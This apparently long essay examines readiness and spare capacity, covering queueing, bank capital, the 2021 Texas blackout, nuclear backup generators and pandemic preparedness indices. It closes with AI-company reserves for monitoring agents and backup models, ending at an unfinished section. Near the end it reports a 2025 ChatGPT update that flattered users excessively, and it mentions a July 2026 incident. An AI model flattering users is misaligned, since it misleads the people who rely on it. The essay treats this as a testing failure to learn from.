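Each job already there delays a new one by one repair time on average, so the average wait w, measured in repair times, equals the average number of jobs present. That number also equals the arrival rate, u jobs per repair time, multiplied by the average time a job stays, which is w + 1 (its wait plus its own repair). So w = u(w + 1), which rearranges to the formula w = u/(1 − u).

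| Share of time busy | Average wait, in repair times | Average wait after a 10% rise in faults |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 4 | 7.3 |
| 90% | 9 | 99 |
| 95% | 19 | Grows without end |

These are long-run averages, and a short surge does less damage. If repairs take ten minutes and somebody is always on duty, the desk can do 144 a day. At 95% load, a 10% surge brings about 150 a day, so the backlog grows by only six or seven a day. But if the surge lasts a month, nearly 200 jobs are waiting at the end, and the desk has so little spare time that clearing them takes almost another month.

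The same model shows why a flexible reserve matters. Suppose one technician repairs only networks, another repairs only databases, and each is busy 80% of the time. If network faults rise by 30%, the first technician's work would take 104% of the available time, so the queue grows without end while the second technician is still idle 20% of the time. If both can do either job, each is busy 92% of the time and the average wait settles at about 5.5 times the average repair time. The company has two technicians either way, but if both can do either job, it doesn't need to predict which kind of fault will increase.

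A shock can also remove capacity. If demand rises by a fraction g and a fraction c of capacity disappears, the load becomes

$$u' = \frac{u(1+g)}{1-c}$$

and the organization can keep up only while u′ is below 1. At 80% load, it fails if demand rises by 25%, if it loses 20% of its capacity, or if demand rises by 10% while it loses 12%. Nobody knows g and c for an unknown shock, but managers can at least work out which combinations would overwhelm them.

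### Bank capital before 2008

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. It can absorb a loss on any asset, so it is about as general as a reserve can be. Two common measures of capital are the risk-weighted ratio, which Dexia reported in its stress test, and the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets. Only the risk-weighted ratio depends on somebody's judgement about which assets are dangerous.

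Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, compared how well such measures predicted failure in the financial crisis. They studied 116 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 had failed or needed heavy government support. For each measure, they found the cutoff that best separated these banks from the rest. In the last column below, a perfect measure would score 100 and a useless one 0.

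| Measure at the end of 2006 | Median failed bank | Median survivor | Share of failures caught minus share of survivors wrongly flagged, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | About 40 |
| Money borrowed from markets and other institutions | $264 billion | $122 billion | About 40 |
| Loans divided by deposits | 1.69 | 1.19 | About 34 |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | About 22 |
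| Cash and government bonds as a share of assets | 4% | 6% | About 14 |

A rule that flagged every bank with a leverage ratio below 4.15% would have caught 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors. It would have flagged the Swiss bank UBS, whose ratio was 1.7%, but missed Wachovia, an American bank with a ratio of 5.6% and large holdings of risky mortgages.

The last row of the table shows that counting reserves can mislead. A bank would use cash and government bonds to repay lenders in a panic, yet the size of this stock was one of the worst predictors. Measures of how much money could leave did much better. Aikman and colleagues suggest that liquid assets are unlikely to last if lenders keep withdrawing. The same logic applies to time-to-survive for a manufacturer's stock of parts.

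These results come from one crisis, and the researchers chose the cutoffs knowing which banks had failed, which inflates the scores. The risk weights in use in 2006 had only a few crude categories, so the comparison provides little evidence about the more elaborate models that banks adopted later. Aikman and colleagues tested those in a simulation. The models were supposed to set capital high enough that losses would exceed it only once in a thousand years. For an average portfolio of corporate loans, a model needed about 20 years of data to meet that target, and few banks have 20 years of data from an economy that stayed the same. The models did better than simple rules for the riskiest loans, though by requiring two to three times as much capital.

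Stock returns show the same pattern. In *Bank Capital*, a study of banks in many countries, Demirgüç-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche (2013) found that differences in capital had little effect on returns before the crisis, but that banks with more capital did better during it. The summary of an earlier version adds that the link was stronger for the leverage ratio than for the risk-weighted ratio, and strongest among large banks and those with less capital to begin with. An analyst who tested the value of capital on pre-crisis data would therefore have concluded that it hardly mattered.

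### The Texas reserve that froze

Texas seemed to have ample spare generating capacity going into the winter of 2020–21. The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, expected to have 82,284 MW of capacity for a peak demand of 57,699 MW. After allowing for customers who had agreed to cut their use, the reserve margin was 49.8%, against a reference level of 13.8%. When an Arctic front arrived in February, more than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the federal energy regulator, FERC, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

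Demand reached a record 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February, 21% above the forecast peak. That alone would have used 85% of the expected capacity. But an average of 34,000 MW, about 41% of that capacity, was unavailable over the next few days. With both figures, the formula for a combined shock gives a load of about 145%. ERCOT ordered cuts of up to 20,000 MW to prevent a complete collapse.

The cold increased the need for heating while it froze sensors, valves and wind turbines at the power stations. It also froze gas wells, and gas production in Texas and two neighbouring states fell by more than half, which left many power stations short of fuel. The blackouts then cut power to gas facilities, because most of those that investigators surveyed were not on the lists of customers to protect. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards or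 reserves at once.

In ERCOT's worst case, extreme demand and extreme breakdowns still left 1,352 MW to spare. ERCOT tested very low wind in a separate case. FERC and NERC calculated that combining the two cases would have shown a shortage of 3,927 MW. The real shortage was several times larger, so the combined case would not have predicted the disaster, but it would have shown that the margin depended on very low wind not coinciding with extreme demand and breakdowns.

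A second readiness measure also did badly. ERCOT required the owners and operators of power stations to declare that they had prepared, or would prepare, for winter, and 147 of the 153 that investigators surveyed did. About 82% of those 147 had at least one generating unit that failed or lost output because of freezing. That figure overstates how badly they prepared, because an owner with many units was more likely to have one freeze. But since almost all of them submitted declarations, the declarations couldn't identify the few that were ready.

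Texas's neighbour to the north, SPP, had planned a margin of 59.1%, and its neighbour to the east, MISO, had planned 48.8%, slightly less than Texas. The same storm hit both, but at their worst points they cut off only 3,418 MW between them, and for hours instead of days. They could bring in nearly 13,000 MW from eastern regions with milder weather, whereas Texas had links for little more than 1,000 MW. SPP also lost a smaller share of its capacity, about 30%, so imports were not the only difference. Still, the planned margin was a poor guide to which grid would cope, and access to reserves outside the storm was a better one.

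Even the reserve for restarting the grid was vulnerable. Texas had 28 "black-start" units, generators that can start without outside power. When the grid came closest to collapse, 14% of their capacity was unavailable. At some point during the freeze, 82% of the units failed, lost output or did not start.

Cold was a known hazard in Texas, where freezes had caused failures in 2011 and 2018. A large general reserve still failed against it, though a known hazard should have been an easier test than an unknown one. Part of the remedy was specific to cold. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* estimates that protecting four types of component from ice and cold could have reduced the Texas outages by 67%. Adding power stations with the same unprotected components would have increased the nominal reserve but helped people without heat less than protecting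 those components.

### Portable generators for nuclear plants

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear plants to prepare for external events worse than those they were designed for. Plants had to be able to keep their fuel cool after a long loss of alternating-current power and of normal access to cooling water, whatever external event caused the loss. To meet the order, plants bought portable generators and pumps, known as FLEX equipment. *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, puts the cost of all the American measures after Fukushima at more than $4 billion.

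A storm partly tested this reserve at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on 10 August 2020. Winds that may have reached 130 mph damaged all six of the plant's external power lines and cut off its external power. Its two permanent emergency generators took over and ran for about 25 hours. The storm also threatened both generators, because the wind had blown debris into their water supply. About ten hours after the storm, the debris clogged a strainer for one generator's cooling system and began to clog the other's. Operators bypassed the clogged strainer, and neither generator failed. NRC's *Operating Experience Related to the Duane Arnold Energy Center Derecho Event* (2021) reports that the wind damaged the FLEX building but not the equipment inside.

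Staff discussed moving the FLEX equipment into position after the storm and decided against it, so the evidence for its value comes from a calculation. NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) estimates that the event had about a 1 in 1,250 chance of leading to core damage, and that the chance would have been roughly ten times higher without FLEX. The analysts assumed that the portable equipment would fail three times as often as permanent equipment. But the early data they cite suggest that portable generators fail to start three to ten times as often, and portable pumps at least eight times as often, so the true benefit may be smaller.

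River Bend, a plant in Louisiana, had five FLEX diesel generators. In September 2019 its staff tried for the first time to start one without the supplier present, and it shut down immediately. The next month the other four also shut down when staff tested them. The supplier got all five running, but in April 2020 one failed again when staff used it to start the large pump it was meant to power. Its protective settings were still the factory defaults, which made it disconnect during the brief voltage drop when a large motor starts. All five had the wrong settings, and three could not have served their purpose.

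NRC's *FLEX Diesel Generator Operational Challenges* (2020) reports that earlier tests had missed this because the supplier increased the load gradually instead of applying it all at once. The plant ran the generators every six months, although the supplier recommended every two weeks for some and monthly for the rest. At another plant, Clinton in Illinois, somebody had miswired a FLEX generator, which would have made motors turn backwards. The spare was wired correctly, so a single fault had not disabled both.

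War has since tested emergency power in a way that planners thinking about Fukushima probably did not have in mind. World Nuclear News' *IAEA experts see tests of generators at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* mentions that Ukraine had added six mobile diesel generators at the plant after the accident. When fighting later cut the last external line, the plant kept its cooling pumps running on emergency diesels. Backup power worked despite the unusual cause of the outage, but it depended on fuel, and World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* reports that military activity had postponed a planned delivery.

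### Counting only what would work

River Bend owned five generators, but only two were usable for the purposes it had bought them for. A useful count of reserves excludes any that the shock itself could disable, that would arrive too late, or that nobody on duty knows how to use.

Common causes make the biggest difference to the arithmetic. Suppose each generator has a 5% chance of failing when needed, and any one of them would be enough. If failures are independent, the chance that two both fail is 1 in 400, and the chance that five all fail is about 1 in 3 million. Now suppose that a tenth of failures have a cause that disables every generator, such as a wrong setting or bad fuel. The chance of losing them all is then

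$$0.005 + 0.045^n$$

where n is the number of generators. With two it is about 1 in 140, and with five it is 1 in 200. Buying a sixth would achieve almost nothing, while buying one of a different design, from a different supplier, could achieve a lot. Failure data on individual machines cannot reveal this. The industry's first reliability figures for 589 pieces of FLEX equipment did not address common-cause failure, according to slides from the NRC.

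Timing can matter just as much. The NRC calculated that if two relief valves had stuck open at Duane Arnold during a total loss of power, core damage would have begun after about 90 minutes. A pump that takes two hours to connect would not count as spare capacity in that accident, though it would in a slower one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry's safety record, points out that a flood could also keep workers from reaching the places where they need to connect the equipment. Its *Nuclear Safety inFLEXibility* adds that the water might submerge the machines that the portable generators are supposed to power.

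Testing is the only good way to learn whether people can use a reserve, and the test has to resemble real use. River Bend's generators passed for years while the supplier's staff ran them under an easy load, but failed when the plant's own staff ran them under a realistic one.

### The case against reserves

Reserves cost money every year and may never be needed. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, cited by FERC and NERC, valued the electricity that Texans went without in the 2021 freeze at $4.3 billion. If such a freeze comes once in ten years, it would be worth spending up to $430 million a year to prevent it. Other estimates put the total damage at $80 billion to $130 billion, which would justify $8 billion to $13 billion a year. Even for a hazard with a known history, then, the justified spending varies up to thirtyfold depending on which losses one counts. For a shock nobody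 has described, the frequency is also a guess, so a precise figure for the right amount of reserve would be misleading.

Organizations can lower the cost of spare capacity by deciding in advance which work to drop. Suppose a team is busy 95% of the time and a fifth of its work can wait a month. If it postpones that work when a surge begins, its load falls to 76%, and a 10% rise in the remaining work brings it to only 84%. The team has a reserve without paying anyone to sit idle. This works only if managers know which jobs can wait and the emergency ends before the postponed work has to be done. Texas had a scheme like this for electricity, but the 2,764 MW that customers had agreed to give up was far less than the 20,000 MW the operators eventually had to cut.

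Another objection is that a reserve encourages people to take more risk. Critics of a minimum leverage ratio for banks argued that banks would meet it and then buy riskier assets, because the ratio ignores how risky assets are. Smith (2020) concludes in *The leverage ratio*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that this seems not to have happened. A rule can still make a measure less informative. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio was a weaker predictor among American banks, which already had to meet a minimum before the crisis.

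Reserves also tend to end up in everyday use. *Utilizing FLEX Equipment for O&M Cost Reduction in Nuclear Power Plants*, from Idaho National Laboratory, proposes using the idle equipment to lower plants' running costs. Many plants already rely on it when they take permanent safety equipment out of service, and some have asked regulators to allow longer outages on that basis. Everyday use can expose problems, and River Bend's staff would have found the wrong settings sooner if they had run the generators more often. But a generator standing in for a broken one is no longer spare, and a plant that still counts it as spare has less protection than its records show.

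All these objections are mainly reasons to manage reserves well. They don't remove the queueing problem, because fairly small shocks of any kind will overwhelm an organization that runs at 95% load. A more basic limit is that reserves help only after somebody has noticed a problem. The Post Office could have employed twice as many investigators and still prosecuted innocent people, as long as everyone believed Horizon's figures.

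### Spare capacity at an AI company

At an AI company, computing power comes closest to a generalizable resource, since the same chips can train models, serve customers or run programs that monitor what AI agents are doing. It is also easier to redirect than a power station, because engineers can usually stop a training run and resume it later from its last saved state. A company could therefore free a lot of computing power for an emergency without keeping chips idle. This reserve depends on whether someone on duty has the authority to interrupt an expensive training run and has practised doing it.

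More computing power for monitoring can also overload the people who read the alerts. If a company doubles its monitoring during an incident and alerts double, reviewers who were busy 80% of the time now have 160% of the work they can do. Automated sorting might reduce that load, but a sorting program that uses the same model that caused the incident may share its faults or have to be switched off with it. A company whose engineers rely on its own model to investigate problems could lose much of its capacity to respond when it shuts that model down. It could keep an older model, or one from another company, ready as a backup.

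A company can easily overstate how many staff it has on call, for the reasons that applied at River Bend. Suppose it lists twelve engineers for emergencies. If the incident has disabled the login system that five of them use, three others have never shut down a model, and two more are on a plane, only two can respond. An unannounced call would reveal this shortage, which the rota doesn't show.

The third reserve is time. If a launch date assumes that every test will go well, anyone who wants to stop and investigate has to argue for a delay, probably before they have much evidence. Two spare weeks would let a team stop for ten days without that argument. Spare weeks are even easier to use up than spare generators, because a team can fill them with extra features and nobody will record the loss.

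## Which readiness scores have been checked against a later disaster?

Most readiness scores are too new, or cover too few organizations, for anyone to compare them with a later disaster. The main exception is the Global Health Security Index. Its builders published scores for 195 countries in October 2019, and within nine months Covid-19 had reached nearly all of them. Researchers have compared the scores with how countries fared many times and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they measured deaths in different ways.

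### How the builders scored 195 countries

The American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the research arm of The Economist built the index. *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes* (Rose, Paterra and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, and eight of its nine authors worked for those organizations. Analysts answered 140 questions about each country from public information and combined the answers into six category scores. Five categories cover preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating patients and following international rules. The sixth, called risk environment, covers conditions such as government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure.

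Each category score is a weighted average. In the 2019 edition, for example, immunisation made up 19.5% of the prevention score and laboratory biosafety 16.1%, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. The overall score runs from 0 to 100. The United States scored highest at 83.5, followed by the UK at 77.9, and the average was 40.2.

The overall score has the same weakness as an average across Hollnagel's grid, because a country that would struggle to notice an outbreak can still score well if its other marks are high.

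Governments also use the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment supported by the World Health Organization (WHO) that covers 19 technical areas. It is meant to help a country track its own progress, whereas the Global Health Security index was designed to compare countries. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the two scores (*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, 2020), so they probably measure much the same thing.

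### Higher scores, more deaths

In an early study, Haider and colleagues found that countries with higher scores on either measure had reported *more* Covid-19 deaths per million people by mid-2020, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation. After they adjusted for the share of people over 65 and other factors, neither score predicted deaths.

They also tested detection, which is closer to what some of the questions cover. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported cases. Leaving out Nepal, an outlier, a country's risk of importing the virus, estimated from flights, explained about 63% of the variation in how soon it found its first case, and the readiness scores explained very little more.

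In October 2020, the correlation between Global Health Security Index scores and reported death rates was still 0.35, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to report higher death rates (Baum, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Explaining covid-19 performance*). Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) studied richer countries and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*.

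A count of published studies is still unfavorable to the index. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 12 studies of mortality. Seven found more deaths where scores were higher, three found no link, and three found fewer deaths. (One study is in two groups because its result changed during the pandemic.) Counting studies is not a good way to settle the question, though, because they all concern the same pandemic and several can share the same mistake.

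One mistake was to judge too early. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed 20 European countries and calculated the correlation between their scores and reported Covid-19 death rates at four dates:

| Date | Correlation between score and death rate |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later. The readiness scores stayed the same over that year while the virus spread to new places. Goldschmidt compares these countries to castles that look strong because nobody has seriously attacked them yet.

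### Counting the deaths properly

Reported deaths are also a poor outcome measure for this test, because a country needs laboratories and working records to report them, and the index gives points for both. A country can therefore look worse than another just because it counts its deaths more accurately.

Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that high-income countries reported about 75% of their estimated Covid-19 deaths up to the end of 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa reported about 9%. After adjusting for income, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with an 11% higher share of deaths reported.

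Age matters too. Covid-19 mostly killed older people, and the countries with high scores tend to have older populations. An earlier paper, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, dealt with both problems by using excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) and dividing them by the number that a country's age structure would lead one to expect:

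$$\text{mortality ratio} = \frac{\text{excess deaths}}{\sum_i u_i\,p_i}$$

Here pᵢ is the number of people in age group i, and uᵢ is that group's Covid-19 death rate in the United States. A ratio below 1 means the country had fewer excess deaths than it would have had at American rates.

Suppose the reference death rate is 0.05% for people under 65 and 1% for everyone else, and compare two invented countries:

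| | Young country | Old country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10 million | 10 million |
| Share aged 65 or over | 5% | 20% |
| Deaths expected at the reference rates | 9,750 | 24,000 |
| Excess deaths | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | 150 | 200 |
| Mortality ratio | 1.54 | 0.83 |

The country with the older population lost more people but did better after adjusting for age. The same adjustment reversed the result across 183 real countries. The correlation between index scores and excess deaths was +0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 after. With income held constant, a score five points higher was associated with a mortality ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79.

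The 2024 paper shows the reversal one step at a time. It compares countries 300 days after their first reported case, before vaccines were widespread, again with income held constant:

| Outcome | Death rate where the score is 10% higher (1 = no difference) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported Covid-19 deaths | 1.09 | 0.98–1.22 |
| Estimated total Covid-19 deaths | 0.99 | 0.89–1.10 |
| Estimated total, adjusted for age | 0.90 | 0.81–1.00 |

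So people could cite the top row to attack the index or the bottom row to defend it. The bottom row is the better measure because there are good reasons for both corrections, whether or not one likes the index.

### Whose estimate of the dead

Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa and many in Asia lack complete death records, so researchers estimate deaths with statistical models. Both papers used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues switched to estimates from WHO or The Economist, the link disappeared. The change in the mortality ratio for five extra points went from −0.21 to +0.07 and +0.01, neither clearly different from zero.

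For countries scoring below 40, the Institute's estimates of excess deaths are generally two to three times as high as WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suggest that the other two groups rely too heavily on reported deaths, which would undercount deaths in low-scoring countries. That is plausible, since post-mortem studies in Africa found about ten times as many Covid-19 deaths as were officially reported. The opposite error is also possible. If a model assumes that weak health systems lead to more deaths, an index of health systems will seem to predict deaths that the assumption added to the estimates.

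Risk environment was the only category in which higher scores were linked to fewer deaths under all three sets of estimates. Its correlation with the mortality ratio was −0.59, and that of one component, government effectiveness, was −0.60. The correlation was weaker for emergency planning (−0.27), and weaker still for running response exercises (−0.12) and emergency response operations (−0.03).

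The authors' affiliations matter because the result depends so much on the choice of data. Three of the 2023 paper's eight authors worked at NTI, and a fourth, Jennifer Nuzzo, had been at the Johns Hopkins center that helped build the index. They declared no competing interests. To their credit, they published the null results they got with WHO's and The Economist's figures. But their conclusion that preparation is "effective in reducing mortality" is too strong for a comparison of countries at one point in time, especially when two of the three data sources gave null results.

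### Rich countries and ready countries

Wealth is the obvious rival explanation, because rich countries can afford hospitals, vaccines and paying people to stay at home as well as laboratories. In the European countries Goldschmidt studied, national income per person predicted excess deaths about as well as the index did (correlations of −0.71 and −0.69, respectively). Income is also easier to obtain than an index score, which requires answers to 140 questions.

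A readiness score can correlate with deaths across all countries even if it is useless for comparing similar countries. Suppose three rich countries score 50, 60 and 70 and have 6%, 4% and 6% more deaths than normal, while three poorer countries score 40, 50 and 60 and have 18%, 16% and 18% more. The correlation between scores and excess deaths is −0.52 across all six countries but zero within each group.

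*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on a readiness index with excess mortality in 59 countries. These countries had complete monthly death records, so the study avoids most of the argument about models. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. Jang, Choi and colleagues concluded that the index works better as a sign of a country's broader capacity than as a way to predict deaths among comparable countries.

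This is the most worrying result for the index, but it does not show that readiness has no effect, because splitting 59 countries leaves groups so small that a modest effect would be easy to miss. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues also split countries by income and found that a 10% higher score was associated with 9% to 22% fewer age-adjusted deaths in all four groups. None of the four results was statistically significant alone, and all of them again depend on the Institute's estimates.

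Adjusting for income can also hide some of the benefit of preparation, such as disease surveillance, if money saves lives partly by paying for it. This is a problem for testing whether preparation works, but anyone who only wants to predict which country will cope can simply check whether the score improves on a forecast made from income alone.

These later studies mostly used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out during the pandemic and so could not have predicted deaths in 2020. The choice of edition probably made little difference, because Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues repeated their analysis with the 2019 edition and got nearly identical results.

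Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries’ progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, examined whether 191 countries kept up routine childhood vaccination, rather than how many people died of Covid-19. This is closer to general resilience because it measures whether ordinary work continued. Average coverage fell from 86.3% before the pandemic to 82.2% in 2021 in countries with readiness scores below 57, but only from 92.9% to 92.2% in countries scoring 57 or more. After adjusting for region and income group, they estimated that a high score prevented a drop of 0.91 percentage points a year.

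The design is good because comparing each country with its own past removes lasting differences between countries. But only 22 countries reached the cutoff of 57, and 19 of them were high-income. The researchers also found the cutoff by trying successive scores until a protective effect appeared, which makes a lucky result more likely. The cutoff would be more convincing if it also held in the next crisis.

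### Why the top scorers did badly

Even after adjustment for age and under-reporting, the United States did much worse than its rank suggested, with only the 41st lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries. Baum and colleagues give ten reasons why the index failed to predict how individual countries would do, and politics is prominent among them. The United States scored well for training epidemiologists, for example, but political interference kept its disease-control agency from applying their work. The UK had planned mainly for influenza and was also busy leaving the European Union.

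Other reasons on their list are factors the index left out or barely measured, such as inequality, sick pay and the strength of community groups. A worker who would lose a week's wages by staying at home may go to work ill, even under a good national plan.

The evidence on trust is less clear. Rose and colleagues used a 100-point scale of how free from corruption people think a country is. Each extra point was associated with 1.9 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people after 100 days and 3.7 fewer after 500 days. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues found a link with public confidence in government, but no link with trust in medical advice after adjusting for income.

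The evidence for border policy is stronger. Rose and colleagues estimated that being an island was associated with about 51 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people after 100 days and 121 fewer after 500 days. Island states had low scores on average, but many of them could keep the virus out. The correlation between index scores and age-adjusted excess mortality was −0.53 across 145 non-island jurisdictions but −0.17 across 49 islands, which is too weak to distinguish from zero.

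The builders also gave points to countries that had not restricted trade or travel because of disease, or had done so only in line with international rules. This may have been backwards for this virus. In the analysis by Rose and colleagues, higher scores on that question were associated with more deaths after 100 days, while Ledesma and colleagues found no link. At the least, the points did not help identify the countries that would cope, and they gave planners who wanted a better score a reason to be wary of border restrictions, which helped New Zealand.

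Explanations like these are easy to produce after the event. In 2020, several writers praised Vietnam, which had scored only 49.1, and attributed its success to its experience with earlier epidemics. By September 2021, Vietnam had more than 13,000 new cases a day. Baum and colleagues published their ten reasons in January 2021, shortly before the correlation they were explaining reversed in Europe.

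The statistics are also unreliable. In Rose and colleagues' model, countries with *less* political and security risk had more excess deaths, while Ledesma and colleagues found the opposite for the same indicator, with a correlation of −0.57. Rose and colleagues also chose their indicators by dropping the least significant ones until about two-thirds of the rest were significant, which makes the remaining results look more reliable than they are. An index rebuilt around whatever mattered in 2020 would fit Covid-19 better but might be no better at predicting the next emergency.

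### Whether prediction is the wrong test

Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that critics expect too much of these indices. They make the points about under-reporting and timing, and add that a single death toll cannot represent how well a country did. Their main objection is that the indices are meant to expose gaps in capacities, such as laboratories, that are necessary but not sufficient for a good response. Governments can hold each other to account for those gaps but not for bad leadership.

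Rose and colleagues make a similar defence with an analogy. A town's fire-readiness score might count working alarms and evacuation drills. The town may still have a deadly fire if people ignore the alarm, but that doesn't make alarms worthless.

The fire alarm analogy is a good one, but it supports testing. One deadly fire in a building with alarms is weak evidence that alarms don't work. But if a thousand buildings with alarms had as many deaths as a thousand similar buildings without them, people would be right to ask whether the alarms worked. A claim that something is necessary is also a fairly strict prediction, because it means that places without it should do badly. Rose and colleagues themselves report that some countries lacked capacities at the start of the pandemic and built them during it. For those capacities, being able to build them quickly may matter more than already having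 them.

A readiness checklist needs to be tested against later disasters even if it is called an inventory. Someone chose its items, and the only reason for a poor country to spend money on closing a gap is the belief that closing it will help. If nobody tests the checklist, countries can spend that money in the wrong place for decades.

Stoto and colleagues also apply their argument inconsistently. They cite the favourable result from 2023 as a sign that the index is a good measure of resilience, so they accept prediction as evidence when it supports the index. They say that this study examined each of the six categories while controlling for the others, and that risk environment had the strongest link. In fact the study analysed each category separately, so the result does not show that risk environment matters independently of the rest.

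They are right that an overall death toll is a crude test of a laboratory. A better test would use a more specific prediction, as with the separate abilities in Hollnagel's grid. A country with good laboratories should detect more of its infections, regardless of what its president does. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, now including Stoto, tested this. After adjusting for income, countries with moderate-high laboratory capacity, the top group in the comparison, detected about 2.1 times as large a share of their infections as countries with none. The score for real-time surveillance and reporting, which sounds at least as relevant, was not associated with the share detected. Someone revising the index could keep the laboratory questions and find out what is wrong with the surveillance ones.

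### Familiar diseases and a new one

*Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) compares 91 countries' scores with deaths from diseases that health officials already knew and from one they did not, Covid-19. Higher scores were associated with fewer deaths from existing infectious diseases in 2019, even after adjusting for age, wealth and access to health care. For Covid-19, higher scores were associated with more reported deaths after three months, and there was no clear link after six and twelve months.

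Jain and colleagues suggest that the evaluation may suit small outbreaks of known diseases better than pandemics of new ones. This makes sense, because the evaluation checks whether a country has a testing system but not whether the country could expand it a hundredfold. In April 2020 the United States had done nearly 4 million tests and Nigeria nearly 7,000.

However, their comparison uses different kinds of data for Covid-19 and for other diseases. The Covid-19 figures were deaths reported by countries, which can be unreliable, while the figures for other diseases came from a research project that estimates deaths worldwide. When Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues corrected Covid-19 deaths for under-reporting and age, a 10% higher Joint External Evaluation score was associated with about 15% fewer deaths after 300 days. Differences in data quality may therefore explain part of the contrast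 between old and new diseases.

### Scores for floods and hurricanes

Natural disasters happen more often than pandemics, so scores for them are easier to check. In *Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (2017), Laura Bakkensen and colleagues compared five well-known American indices, three of resilience and two of vulnerability, with disaster damage, deaths and official disaster declarations in the southeastern United States. Four indices were related to damage in the direction theory predicts, three to deaths, and only two to declarations.

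Whether an index "works" therefore also depends on the outcome used to check it. A disaster declaration is a strange measure of harm because officials have to request it, and a well-organized place may be better at doing so. Competence can make the record look worse, as it can with reported Covid-19 deaths and medication errors. Damage in dollars has a different bias, because a storm destroys more value where houses are expensive. An index that was related to all three outcomes would be more convincing than one that did well only on the outcome its designers preferred.

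These results are more encouraging than the early ones for Covid-19, but hurricanes and floods are among the region's most familiar hazards. A county can do well against them because of what it learned from earlier storms and floods.

### One pandemic is one draw

The 183 countries in the study all faced the same virus. Covid-19 mostly killed the old and spread from people without symptoms, and islands had time to close their borders. If the disease had mainly killed children or spread through food, the countries could have ranked differently by outcome, even with their readiness scores unchanged.

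A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the correlation between a score and its outcome varies from one disaster to another with a standard deviation of τ. If researchers study E disasters with n countries in each, the uncertainty (standard error) in their estimate of the average correlation is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2 + 1/n}{E}}$$

If τ is 0.3, one disaster with 183 countries gives an uncertainty of 0.31, and even an infinite number of countries would only reduce it to 0.30. Two disasters with 50 countries each would give 0.23, with fewer observations in total. Nobody knows the real value of τ, but in Goldschmidt's 20 countries the correlation moved from +0.52 to −0.71 within a single pandemic, so τ is unlikely to be tiny. For AI companies, n is also very small.

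Researchers have had few disasters to check scores against. *No Place to Hide?* (2026), a review of resilience to global catastrophes, reports that most of the studies it found on biological risks examined Covid-19 and only a handful examined pandemics or biological risks more generally.

Covid-19 was a known kind of threat. The report that came with the 2019 scores discussed a fast-spreading respiratory disease that could overwhelm countries' ability to manage it, and concluded that no country was fully prepared. Both statements were correct. The builders were much worse at predicting which countries would handle such a disease well, and ranked the United States and the UK first and second.

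Testing readiness for unspecified surprises would require events that the index was not designed for. The risk environment score is the best candidate, since it was associated with Covid-19 deaths under all three estimates of those deaths and much of it has little to do with disease. If effective government helps a country cope with almost anything, the 2019 scores should also predict which countries recover fastest from blackouts, earthquakes or cyberattacks, after adjusting for income. Researchers could test this with events that have already happened.

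## What did the AI incidents of summer 2026 show about readiness?

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in trials with a sample of users, but that no pre-release test had measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the other results were good. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

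Researchers had studied sycophancy for years, but nobody had put it on the list of tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's checks again had a gap and some staff had again noticed something odd, but this time the harm reached another company.

### Sixty days of signals

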